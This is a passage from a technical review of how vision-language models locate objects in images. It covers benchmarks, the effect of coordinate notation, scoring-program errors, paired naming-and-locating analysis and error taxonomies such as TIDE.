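| Say whether A is left or right of B | 98 | 98 | 85 | 100 |
| Name both objects: "The … is to the left of the …" | 26 | 96 | 39 | 88 |
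| Name one object: "The … is on the left side of the table" | 88 | 98 | 89 | 97 |

Llama 3.2 was right 98% of the time when asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, so it must have had usable information about the layout of nearly every picture. Yet with the same pictures it filled in both names correctly only 26% of the time. Misnaming can't explain this, because even a model that named each object correctly only 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get both names right in 92% of the pictures. Llama 3.2 could also do the task when it had the description, scoring 96%. It failed only when it had to take the layout from a picture and express it in this form.

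Many of the errors fit a bias towards particular answers. When InstructBLIP had to supply the missing word in "A is to the … of B", it was right 92% of the time when A was on the left and 12% when A was on the right, so it must have answered "left" almost every time. When Llama 3.2 had to choose a false statement, 96% of the statements it chose began with the object on the right. The three models averaged 88% accuracy on true statements and 66% on false ones, which is consistent with a bias towards answering "true".

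The problem has not disappeared, although the three models are old and the newest ones may be steadier. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) turned What'sUp into yes-or-no questions. After one version of retraining, a model's accuracy on these questions fell from 95.6% to 76.8%, while its accuracy on left and right stayed at 99.0%.

### Letters, circles and lines

Drawings let researchers control distances exactly. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial models on BlindTest, a set of seven tasks with simple drawings. The models averaged 58.1%, compared with 24% for random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 77.8%. Several tasks involve counting or following lines, so the average reflects more than the ability to locate objects.

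In the task closest to a location-only question, a red oval surrounds one letter of a word such as "Subdermatoglyphic", and the model has to name that letter. All four models could spell the whole word with the oval in place, but they identified the circled letter only 79% of the time on average. Their wrong answers were often a letter next to the circled one, which means they had read the letters correctly but misjudged the oval's position by one place.

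The researchers then added up to three spaces between the letters. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 13, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95%. Only 12 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40 remaining errors, or about 1.5% of all its answers, were errors of location, in which it named a neighbouring letter. The other 28 were errors of recognition, such as reading "q" as "g", or an "a" inside the oval as "@".

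Another task is to determine whether two circles overlap. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 97% of the time when the circles overlapped by 5% of their diameter, but only 18% of the time when a gap of the same size separated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 64% of the time for the overlap and 82% for the gap. Neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. GPT-4o seems to have leaned towards answering "yes" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "no". With a gap of half a diameter, GPT-4o scored 96% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100%.

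Extra space can fix errors caused by crowding but not those caused by a familiar picture. When asked to count overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic rings, Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never counted more than five correctly, and 99.7% of its wrong answers were "five". Once the circles no longer overlapped, both Claude models counted them with at least 96% accuracy, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still had trouble with larger numbers. The researchers attribute Gemini's errors to the famous Olympic logo.

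To find out whether the image encoder lost the fine detail, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5. Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the image from vectors inside the network. Probes on the encoders' output were at least 99.5% accurate at detecting whether two circles overlapped and at counting the intersections of two lines. The full models scored 73% and 84% on the circles, and 33% and 38% on the lines, where random guessing would score 33%.

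The encoder had therefore kept the information, but the language model did not turn it into the right answer. However, each probe had been trained on thousands of labelled drawings to answer a single question, while the models had no such practice. The probes also used the average of all the patch vectors, which mixes information from the whole picture. They show that the encoder registered a gap between the circles, but give little evidence about whether it registered where the gap was.

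Scores on BlindTest have risen more slowly than those on What'sUp. A later version of the study reports 72.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 71.6% for a variant that reasons at length before answering. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a page that collects benchmark results, listed 61.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Both are small models, so their scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

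### Copying a coloured grid

A more recent drawing task uses many positions instead of one or two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, showed models a square grid of coloured cells, with a key such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and asked them to write out the grid as rows of numbers. Commercial models copied 3-by-3 grids perfectly. The colours are easy to recognise, so the difficulty lies in putting each one in the right place.

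GPT-5.2 copied 94.3% of 12-by-12 grids perfectly, and Gemini 3 Pro copied all of them perfectly. At 20 by 20, GPT-5.2 copied no grids perfectly and got 64.4% of the cells right, while Gemini 3 Pro copied 47.3% of the grids perfectly and got 84.3% of the cells right. At 32 by 32, both models' cell accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among three colours. Small open models failed on much smaller grids. Qwen3-VL-8B got 69.6% of the cells right at 6 by 6 and 34.6% at 12 by 12.

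On 20 by 20 grids, Gemini 3 Pro seems either to keep track of its position throughout or to lose it and then make many errors. It read 84.3% of cells correctly overall and copied nearly half the grids without error, so it must have got only about 70% of the cells right in the rest. If it misread cells independently, it would almost never copy all 400 correctly. Error maps for two open models are consistent with this, since their accuracy mostly declines from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write the numbers.

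More colours made the task easier, though they should have made it harder if the problem were recognition. On 6-by-6 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 69.6% with three colours to 82.2% with ten, where guessing would score only 10%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied colours act as landmarks. BlindTest had a similar result when models counted the rows and columns of a table. Putting a word in each cell raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26% to 53%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 60% to 89%.

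Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the image encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The probes recovered every cell of 32-by-32 grids, in which each cell coincides with one patch. They did worse on denser grids, especially for cells that crossed patch boundaries. InternVL3.5-38B has a larger encoder than the 14B version, and its probe was more accurate on the densest grids, but the full model got 39.6% of the cells right on 12-by-12 grids, compared with 46.2% for the 14B model.

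These probes keep the layout that averaging destroys because the researchers arranged the patch vectors in their proper rows and columns. The probe only had to read the colour at each place. The language model receives the same information as a sequence of visual tokens and has to match each token to its row and column. It must do this while writing up to 1,024 numbers in order, so a low score may reflect the length of the answer as well as difficulty in finding a single cell.

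## How the form of the answer changes the score

A model's score can depend on how a test describes positions, even when the model only has to pick one from a list instead of writing out a whole grid. Frontera Del Valle measured this on his 200 COCO photographs with what he calls a convention swap. He kept the photograph, the question, the order of the options and the form of the reply the same, and changed only the answer convention, which is the notation a test uses for positions.

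### Nine cells in three notations

His two tasks are LOCATE, in which the model chooses which of nine cells contains a named object, and IDENTIFY, in which it chooses which of six objects is in a given cell. In both, the model replies with the number of an option.

One LOCATE item is about a microwave in a photograph 640 pixels wide and 426 high. In English, the options begin "1=center, 2=bottom-right, 3=middle-left". In pixels, the same options begin "1=(320, 213), 2=(533, 355), 3=(106, 213)", where each pair of numbers is the centre of a cell. The pixel prompt also gives the size of the image, the origin and the direction of each axis. A third version uses normalized coordinates from 0 to 999, so the central cell becomes (500, 500).

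Qwen3-VL-4B scored 68.5% on LOCATE with English names, 59.5% with normalized coordinates, and 20.0% with pixels. The chance-corrected scores were 0.65, 0.54, and 0.10. The objects were the same in each version, and the model located most of them when the cells had names, so the pixel score alone would greatly understate its ability to locate objects.

Frontera Del Valle ruled out object size, numerical precision and prompt length as other explanations for the gap between names and pixels. The gap was 44 to 53 points for small, medium and large objects. It grew slightly, to 52 points, when he ran the model at 8-bit instead of 4-bit precision. In a similar test with coloured squares, accuracy was 15.8 points higher with the normalized prompt than with the pixel prompt, even though the normalized prompt was four tokens longer.

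Replying with a number also lowers accuracy very little. When Qwen3-VL-4B was asked for the colour of a square, it was right 84.4% of the time if it replied with a colour word and 83.8% if it replied with the number of a listed word. When the list gave angles on a colour wheel instead of words, accuracy fell to 21.8%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing.

English names are also a notation, so they measure the model's knowledge of position only indirectly. On a four-by-four grid, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 26.0% with names and 7.5% with pixels, where guessing would score 6.3%. The fall from 68.5% to 26.0% may mean the model knows positions only roughly. But the sixteen cells have no everyday names, so some of the fall may come from the wording.

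### Models that learned different units

Developers have no common standard for writing positions. *ExpVG* (2025) gives the example of a box in a 640 by 640 pixel image that can be written as [32, 32, 320, 320] in pixels, [5, 5, 50, 50] in whole percentages or [0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.5] in fractions. According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), some models instead divide the image into a grid of fixed bins and give positions as bins.

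Frontera Del Valle ran LOCATE on five models, including the versions of Gemini and GPT-4o that their developers served on 20 September 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | English names | Normalized | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 5.0 | 59.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0 | 19.0 | 13.5 |
| Gemini | 94.5 | 94.0 | 79.0 |
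| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 22.0 | 34.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B are practically tied when they answer with English names. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads by 39 points when the answers are in pixels, and Qwen3-VL-4B leads by more than 54 when they are in normalized coordinates. A benchmark that used only pixels or only normalized coordinates would show a large difference between the models, and which model came first would depend on the notation.

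The difference probably comes from training, since Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL each do better in the units they learned. According to the developers' reports, Qwen2.5-VL learned to give positions in pixels of the input image, while Qwen3-VL learned a scale from 0 to 1,000.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 5.0% with normalized coordinates, which is below chance and suggests a systematic mistake. The invented kitchen photograph is 640 by 480 pixels, with the microwave's centre at pixel (530, 240), and the correct normalized option is (833, 500). If a model read the options as pixels, (833, 500) would lie outside the picture, and the option nearest the microwave would be (500, 167), which stands for the top-centre cell.

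Frontera Del Valle found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the option this misreading predicts in 53.0% of trials, compared with 11.8% expected from its general answering habits. Qwen3-VL-4B made the opposite mistake with pixels, reading them as thousandths of the image, in 28.0% of trials, compared with an expected 11.4%. At least half of its answers in pixels therefore fit neither the correct reading nor this misreading. He thought of the test only after seeing the scores and rejecting ten other explanations, such as a mirrored or rotated grid, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. Still, chance is very unlikely to produce a difference as large as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

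When a model writes its own coordinates, the size of the error from such a confusion depends on the object's position and the size of the image. If the scoring program reads a horizontal position of x pixels as thousandths of an image W pixels wide, it misplaces the answer by

x × |1 − W/1000| pixels.

If pixel coordinates are misread as thousandths of the image width, an object 600 pixels from the left edge of a 640-pixel-wide image is placed 216 pixels too far left, while one 50 pixels from the edge is off by only 18. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, the same mistake causes no error. Across photographs of different sizes, a mistake about units can therefore be hard to distinguish from erratic judgement of position.

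Gemini is much better at the task but still loses 15.5 points with pixels. Part of this loss comes from the 5.5% of answers that the scoring program could not interpret. Without them, the gap is 11.1 points. GPT-4o is weak in every notation. Its 5-point loss with pixels could be chance, though it loses 17 points with normalized coordinates. Neither model showed the confusion of units found in the two Qwen models, so Gemini's remaining loss is unexplained.

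### Attaching the wrong name

Putting the English name of the cell beside each pixel coordinate, as in "(320, 213) [center]", raised Qwen3-VL-4B's LOCATE score from 20.0% to 39.0%, but the model may have relied only on the names. To test this, Frontera Del Valle gave every coordinate the name of a different cell. Each item then had one option with the right coordinate and another with the right name, so the model's choice showed which it had followed.

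He calls the resulting measure readership:

ρ = P(model chooses the right coordinate when it has a wrong name) / (1/K),

where K is the number of options. A value of 1 means the model chooses the right coordinate no more often than by guessing. With nine options and pixels, Qwen3-VL-4B followed the coordinate in 16.0% of trials, so ρ = 0.16/0.111 = 1.44. It followed the name in 25.0% and neither in 59.0%. With normalized coordinates, it followed the coordinate in 45.0% of trials, a readership of 4.05, and the name in only 14.0%.

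The model therefore made little use of pixels but often followed the familiar units when a name contradicted them. Adding pixels to the correct names also lowered its score by 29.5 points. For the other models, readership of pixels was 1.12 for InternVL3-2B, 1.89 for GPT-4o, 4.86 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 6.62 for Gemini.

Readership did not predict accuracy, however. Before testing two more notations, Frontera Del Valle preregistered a prediction that the one with higher readership would also have higher accuracy. Grid references from A1 to C3 had a readership of 1.26 and percentages 1.30. Both were below the 1.44 for pixels, so both should have scored under 20.0%. Instead, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.0% with grid references and 23.0% with percentages, the reverse of the predicted order. He explains that readership depends on how strongly the model favors the English name as well as on how well it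 can use the coordinate. High readership therefore shows that a model uses a notation, but low readership does not show how badly it will do with that notation alone.

### When the question gives the position

In IDENTIFY, the question gives the location and the answer options are objects. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 96.0% when the question named the cell in English, 97.0% when it used normalized coordinates and 92.5% when it used pixel coordinates. Frontera Del Valle concludes that coordinates lower accuracy substantially when they are the answer options but barely affect it when they are in the question.

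The photographs are weak evidence for this, because a model may not need the position to answer. For the photograph with the microwave, the six options are a fork, a kite, a bottle, a microwave, a baseball glove and a donut. If the microwave is the only one of these in the picture, the model can answer by checking which listed object is present. Frontera Del Valle does not say how he chose the wrong options. One of his controls also suggests that position mattered little. When the question gave a pixel coordinate with the wrong cell name beside it, accuracy was still 93.5%. The model could have ignored the name and used the coordinate, but that would be surprising given how little it used pixels in LOCATE.

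His test with coloured squares largely avoids this problem. Each picture has four squares in different cells, and the model chooses among six colours. A model that ignored the position would be right only about a quarter of the time if the four colours differ. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 96.7% with English names, 90.8% with normalized coordinates and 76.7% with pixels. Putting pixels in the question therefore lowered the score by 20 points, compared with 28 points when they were the answer options in LOCATE. Coordinates are still harder to use as answers, but the difference is much smaller than it appeared with the photographs.

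The squares also compare the two tasks more fairly. With English names, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 96.7% on IDENTIFY and 70.8% on LOCATE, or 0.96 and 0.67 after correction for chance. The gap is about as large as on the photographs, so easy distractors cannot fully explain it. To report the colour in the top-left cell, the model has to pick out that cell, and it nearly always did. It must therefore have had usable information about position in most of these pictures, and its difficulty was going from a colour to the name of a cell.

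These results come mainly from a 4-billion-parameter model at 4-bit precision. The photographs come from one dataset with many pictures of people. Frontera Del Valle tried only one wording for each notation. The grid is coarse, and choosing a cell from a list is a different task from writing out a bounding box.

### Answers the scoring program cannot read

Scoring programs can also mark correct answers as wrong. Frontera Del Valle found five such errors in his own work. SmolVLM-2B, a small open model, scored between 16% and 30% on the colour task because it answered " Green", with a leading space and a capital letter, while the program checked for "green". In his first run with a commercial model, he limited the output to eight tokens, and the model used them all on reasoning, so all ten answers were empty. He discovered both problems by reading the models' outputs.

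Evaluators handle these problems differently. *IoU-PD* (2026) converts every model's boxes to a single normalized scale before scoring, and counts a response as invalid if its program cannot extract four coordinates. *Point-It-Out* (2025) uses a different prompt for each model family. Its prompt for GPT models asks for "normalized integers" between 0 and 1, which taken literally allows only 0 and 1, but later specifies decimal numbers. Its prompt for Qwen models asks for a box in JSON, a standard data format, and does not mention units.

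Some models fail to produce coordinates. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used one prompt that listed the boxes in an image and asked for the number of the right one, and two that asked for its coordinates. The coordinate prompts often produced nothing usable. When asked for the box around a large poster leaning against a wall, one model repeated the request as a question. That reply doesn't follow the format or show whether the model had found the poster.

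### Drawing the answer

Models that generate images can mark a position without writing numbers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Show, Don't Tell*, asked such models to put a cyan dot on a described object. A program looked for cyan that was not in the original picture, calculated the dot's centre and checked whether it fell inside the object's outline. Text models received the same 35 items and wrote the point as coordinates from 0 to 1.

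GPT Image 2 marked the right object in 27 of the 35 pictures, while GPT-5.4 wrote a correct point for 20. These are different models, so the form of the answer may not explain the gap. SenseNova-Vision-7B-MoT can answer either way, and it was right 26 times when writing and 31 times when drawing. This is a closer comparison, but a difference of five pictures could easily be chance. Written coordinates can also work well. Cosmos3-Nano, a text model, was right 30 times, compared with 31 for people.

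Some misses were small. When asked to locate a bus in front of others, GPT-5.4 gave a point just outside the bus's outline and got no credit, as it would have for a point in the opposite corner of the image.

A drawn answer still has to be interpreted. GPT Image 2 scored 77% on these items when the usual program read its drawings. When Wang and colleagues had vision-language models read them instead, it scored 69% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 23% with Llama 4 Scout. Still, most wrong answers came from the drawing rather than the reading. The 11 drawing systems gave 234 unsuccessful answers to these items, and in 193 of them the program found a dot, but in the wrong place.

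*SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026) had ordinary vision-language models draw on images in SVG, a format that describes shapes in text. On tasks such as following a maze, this method was up to 28.5 percentage points more accurate than systems that edit images or have special training in sketching. An SVG drawing still contains coordinates, so this gain cannot come from avoiding numbers.

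### Favourite coordinates in large images

A model may also give coordinates that are in the right units but have little to do with the picture. In *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this by shuffling the position codes of the image patches and asking Qwen2.5-VL for coordinates, which it gives in pixels, as it was trained to.

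With shuffled position codes, the model's answers clustered instead of spreading across the image as random guesses would. The average distance between two answers was about 0.16 of the image's diagonal, compared with 0.40 to 0.44 with normal position codes. The model seems to be biased towards a few coordinates. Tao and colleagues report similar clusters of errors on high-resolution images even without shuffling. They think this happens because position codes become less reliable in large images.

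Their correction compares each digit's probability in the normal run with its probability in several shuffled runs. For each digit d, the corrected score is

log p(d | normal codes) − α · log p(d | shuffled codes),

where the second term is an average over the shuffled runs. This lowers the chance of digits that the model would favour anyway. The weight α is 0.55 for the first digit of each coordinate and falls by 60% with each further digit, because an error in the first digit moves the point furthest. In one example, the correct position was (659, 857) and the model answered (1024, 512). With shuffled codes it answered (1024, 356), which suggests that 1024 was a habit. The corrected answer was right.

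Across a whole test of high-resolution screenshots, where the average target covers 0.07% of the screen, the correction raised accuracy only slightly, from 11.6% to 13.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 18.5% to 19.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The shuffling experiment shows that the prior exists, but the small gains could mean either that it causes few of the errors or that this correction removes only a small part of it.

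### How much of a low score is due to notation

When a test uses unfamiliar units, notation can account for most of a model's errors. Qwen3-VL-4B got 80% of the LOCATE items wrong with pixels but only 31.5% wrong with English names, so changing the notation cut its errors by about 60%. With normalized coordinates, which are close to the scale it learned, it got 40.5% wrong, and changing to English names cut those errors by only about a fifth. Gemini's score with normalized coordinates leaves almost no errors that notation could account for.

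These shares apply to choosing from a list. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing a box with writing its coordinates in crowded scenes, where a description has to single out one object among many of the same kind. Six open models chose the right one of four marked boxes between 52.9% and 59.3% of the time. When they had to write the coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, they were right between 8.3% and 25.1% of the time, even though the box only had to overlap the target more than any other annotated object.

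Guessing would get 25% right with marked boxes and about 9% with written ones. A gap remains after correcting for chance. Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the six models in both formats, scores 0.46 with marked boxes and 0.18 with written ones. Besides changing the notation, marking four boxes leaves the model with three wrong objects to rule out instead of about thirteen, and Mundra and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest score for written boxes, 8.3%, which is no better than chance. It learned to write coordinates in pixels, so the coordinate scale may have contributed to its low score.

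Notation explains less in a test on medical images from *Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3.5-27B's boxes had an average IoU of 4.4% when the researchers read the numbers as pixels, and 13.3% in a separate run when they read them on a scale from 0 to 1,000. After further training on the task, the model reached 77.2%. Changing the units therefore recovered about 9 of the 73 points between the original model and the trained one. The other 64 points reflect more than poor localization, because the task also requires comparing several scans, and many of the original model's boxes were degenerate or copied.

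## Asking what and where about the same image

Changing the notation shows how much of a low location score comes from the form of the answer, but not whether the model recognised the object it failed to locate. Separate totals for naming and locating, such as Frontera Del Valle's scores on IDENTIFY and LOCATE, do not show this either, because a model could name the objects in some pictures and locate the objects in others. The most direct check is to ask both questions about every object and count how often the model answers both, only one, or neither correctly.

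### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical test, each of 100 images has one main object. The examiner asks the model what the object is. In a separate conversation, the examiner names the object and asks where it is. Keeping the conversations separate prevents one answer from helping with the other.

| | Located | Not located | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| Not named | 3 | 7 | 10 |
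| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model named 90 of the 100 objects and located 60, a raw gap of 30 percentage points. Among the 90 objects it named, it located 57, or 63%. This conditional accuracy is only slightly above the overall 60% because naming errors were rare. The model had named 33 of the 40 objects it failed to locate, so failure to recognise the object can explain at most seven of those failures, unless some of the names were guesses.

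Conditional accuracy can't be calculated from the totals alone. If the model named 90 of 100 objects and located 60, it could have done both for anywhere from 50 to 60 objects, so its conditional accuracy could be between 56% and 67%. If it had named 60 and located 60, the range would be 33% to 100%.

The raw gap depends only on the images where the model got one question right and the other wrong, since (33 − 3)/100 = 0.30. McNemar's test uses the same 36 images. If naming and locating were equally hard, each of these images would be as likely to be "named only" as "located only", and about 18 of each would be expected. The test statistic is

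(33 − 3)² / (33 + 3) = 25,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 33 to 3 about once in four million tries. The standard error of the gap is √(36 − 30²/100)/100, or 5.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 20 to 40 points.

Conditional accuracy is also biased, because the images in which a model names the object correctly tend to be easier ones, with large objects near the centre. These objects are probably easier to locate too, so the 63% may overstate how well the model locates objects in general.

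### When the two questions are not equally hard

The same scores of 90% for naming objects and 60% for locating them can reflect very different gaps in ability. If the model chose between two names and among nine regions, the chance-corrected scores would be 0.80 and 0.55. If it named objects freely, with almost no chance of a lucky guess, but chose only between "left" and "right" for location, they would be 0.90 and 0.20. Raw scores can also differ when the model is equally good at both tasks. If it could answer 55% of each type of question and guessed the rest, it would score 77.5% with two names and 60% with nine regions.

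Scoring one answer more strictly than the other has a similar effect. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* uses two prompts for each image. In one, the model lists all the objects it can find from COCO's categories, and a name counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the reply. In the other, the model draws a box, and its score is the average of its pass rates at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The microwave box drawn 30 pixels too far to the right would pass only the lowest threshold and earn a third of a point, while the word "microwave" anywhere in a long list earns a full point. This difference in strictness would matter a great deal to anyone who subtracted one score from the other. It matters less for the study's main purpose, which is to see how each score changes when the researchers intervene in the network. For example, shuffling visual tokens harms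 locating but not naming.

A yes-or-no question can make recognition look perfect when every image contains the object. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness Assessment of Recent Large Vision-Language Models*, asked whether medical images contained polyps, which are growths on the lining of the bowel. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" for all the images in a set where every image contained a polyp, but also for 98.3% of a set where only a quarter did. In a two-by-two table built from the first set, every failure to locate a polyp would count as "named only", although the model may not have recognised any of the polyps.

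*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check of recognition in a study of factual questions about people, landmarks and species. It counts a model as recognising something only if the model answers "yes" to the true name and "no" to three false names of the same kind. A model that always answers "yes" never passes, and one that answers at random passes about 6% of the time. The same check would suit the naming half of a location test.

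### Right answers with wrong boxes

*MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 4,500 questions about photographs, each with four objects as options. In the same reply, the model must choose the correct object and draw a box around it with an IoU of at least 0.5. One question is which round object is closest to a groom from his own perspective. Questions combine up to three conditions, covering an object's attributes, position and relation to other things. Half the questions take the viewpoint of someone in the scene.

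Across 37 models, an average of 59% of correct answers came without a correct box, but this share varied greatly between models. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Answer correct (%) | Answer and box correct (%) | Correct answers without a correct box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.7 | 40.6 | 37 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 57.9 | 11.5 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1 | 3.2 | 93 |
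| Molmo2-8B | 41.8 | 0.3 | 99 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.9 | 33.4 | 18 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 40.8 | 9.7 | 76 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B, thinking mode | 42.1 | 27.4 | 35 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models such as Molmo2 answer through shortcuts, without any spatial understanding. The models may instead represent roughly where the object is but have never learned to write an accurate bounding box. Several of the study's own results favour this explanation.

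On questions with a single condition and an outside observer's viewpoint, Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B both chose the right object 76.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-32B also drew a correct box for 61.6% of these questions, and Molmo2-8B for 0.3%. All four options are objects in the photograph, and the annotators rejected questions with options that could be ruled out without looking at it. A model could hardly reach 76.4% from the wording alone, although a visual shortcut, such as assuming that the largest object is the closest, might help.

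The researchers also rescored the answers with a looser rule that only requires the centre of the predicted box to fall inside the true one. Molmo2-8B rose from 35th place to 10th, so its boxes must often have been in the right place but the wrong size. The boxes' average IoU on correct answers was 8.8%, about the score of a box centred on the object but only 30% as wide and 30% as high.

Most other models kept roughly the same rank under the looser rule, and Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the strict rule is fair. But ranks can stay the same while every score rises, so the stable ranks do not show how many of the failed boxes were near misses.

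When InternVL-3.5-38B answered correctly, it failed to give a correct box 76% of the time in its ordinary mode and 35% of the time when it reasoned before answering (thinking mode). Its answer accuracy was nearly the same in both modes. The box score in ordinary mode therefore understates how well the model can locate objects with the same image encoder. The researchers attribute the high box score in thinking mode to the 38B version's larger encoder, but in ordinary mode the 38B version did no better on boxes than the 4B version, so a larger encoder cannot be enough by itself.

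Other studies also suggest that the ability to write boxes depends on training. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (2026) scored five models on naming objects and drawing boxes around them in scenes from point-and-click puzzle games. One model, UI-Tars, wrote only single points, even when the researchers told it to draw a rectangle by dragging the mouse. It therefore has no box score, though it named objects about as well as Qwen2.5, the model it came from. Gemini and GPT named objects well and put their boxes close to the right place, but the boxes overlapped the objects poorly, and both models rounded their coordinates to the nearest ten. The two Qwen models drew better boxes but were weaker at naming.

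*GroundSight* (2025) notes that the original training of general-purpose models such as Llama 3.2 may not have included bounding-box data, and reports that localization improved at each stage of further training on boxes. This gain is hard to interpret because the training could have taught the model to find objects or only to output positions it already represented internally.

A correct box is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that guesses "cake" can then draw a good box around the cake and get full credit if the guess was right. Qwen3-VL-32B drew a correct box for 82% of its correct answers, even though nearly half of those answers would have been lucky guesses if it had simply known some answers and guessed the rest. The combined score tests whether a model can locate the object it chose, but not whether it chose the object by working out where things were.

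### Sorting the errors

In a two-by-two table, a slightly loose box and a box on the wrong object count as the same failure. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sorts errors more finely, into six types, for object detectors, which are programs that find and label objects in a picture. It compares each predicted box with the dataset's labelled boxes. The IoU threshold is 0.5 for a correct location and 0.1 for having found anything at all.

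The table below applies it to the invented kitchen photograph, where the microwave's true box is 100 by 100 pixels and no other labelled object is nearby. All the predicted boxes are the correct size but too far right.

| Error type | Example | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | "Oven", 30 pixels off | 0.54 |
| Wrong place | "Microwave", 50 pixels off | 0.33 |
| Both | "Oven", 50 pixels off | 0.33 |
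| Duplicate | A second "microwave" box, 30 pixels off, when a more confident one already matches | 0.54 |
| Background | "Microwave", 90 pixels off | 0.05 |
| Missed | No box for the microwave | None |

This scheme records a localization error only when the predicted box is close to the correct position. If a box of the right size is more than 82 pixels off, the scheme counts it as a background error and the microwave as missed. This would happen if a model put the microwave in the opposite corner of the kitchen.

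Bolya and colleagues correct all the errors of one type and measure how much the detector's average precision rises, because counting errors does not show how much each type matters. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and gives correct boxes higher confidence than incorrect ones. The researchers start from the original results each time, because correcting the types one after another makes the later ones look more important.

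For Mask R-CNN, a standard detector with a score of 61.7, correcting localization errors would add 6.2 points, classification errors 3.3 and missed objects 7.0. Raising the IoU threshold for a correct location from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the gain from correcting localization errors to 55.1 points and reduces the gain from correcting classification errors to 0.2. The boxes are the same in both cases, so a strict threshold by itself can make a detector seem good at identifying objects but poor at locating them.

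Bad annotations caused 30 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident localization errors, for example when the labelled box was too large, and 50 of its 100 most confident background errors.

The error categories also describe a detector's output, not its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced errors through the parts of a detector and found that most errors in TIDE's localization category came from the part that assigns classes. This can happen when a detector proposes several boxes for an object and its classifier rejects the best-placed one.

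The scheme needs changes for a vision-language model. The model usually gives no confidence scores with its boxes, so Jiang and colleagues did not use average precision. A location-only question also names the object to find, so a model that mistakes an oven for a microwave draws a neat box around the oven instead of giving a wrong label. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) treats such boxes as a distinct kind of error. Its method predicts a model's box from the network's internal state and compares it with the box the model writes. A mismatch can indicate a wrong object without a labelled answer.

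### Failures that were correct detections

Even a careful sorting of errors relies on the dataset's labels. Yen (2026), in *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, examined a two-part system. Gemma-3 4B, a small vision-language model, lists the objects in a picture, and a separate detector, YOLO-World, draws a box for each name. The method Yen studied scores the boxes, regardless of their labels, separately from the names. On 5,000 COCO images, the box score was 0.21 and the naming score was 0.46, so the system appeared much better at naming objects than at locating them.

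Much of that gap came from how the naming score is computed. It uses CLIP to judge whether a predicted name is close enough in meaning to a labelled one, with similarity thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, but CLIP gives even "banana" and "airplane" a similarity of 0.73. When Yen shuffled the names at random among the boxes, they still scored 0.33. With a different text encoder, the original names scored 0.22, close to the box score, and the shuffled names scored 0.003. Yen does not conclude that naming and locating were equally good, because the second encoder gives low scores to valid names for things COCO does not label.

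Yen then examined the 12,139 of 27,273 detections that counted as failures because their boxes had an IoU below 0.5 with every labelled object. Only 14.3% of these were loose boxes on the object the system had named. Another 32.5% overlapped no labelled object, and 53.3% overlapped only an object with a different label. The last group included many boxes around helmets, hats and shoes. COCO has no categories for these items, so the nearest labelled box was that of the person wearing them.

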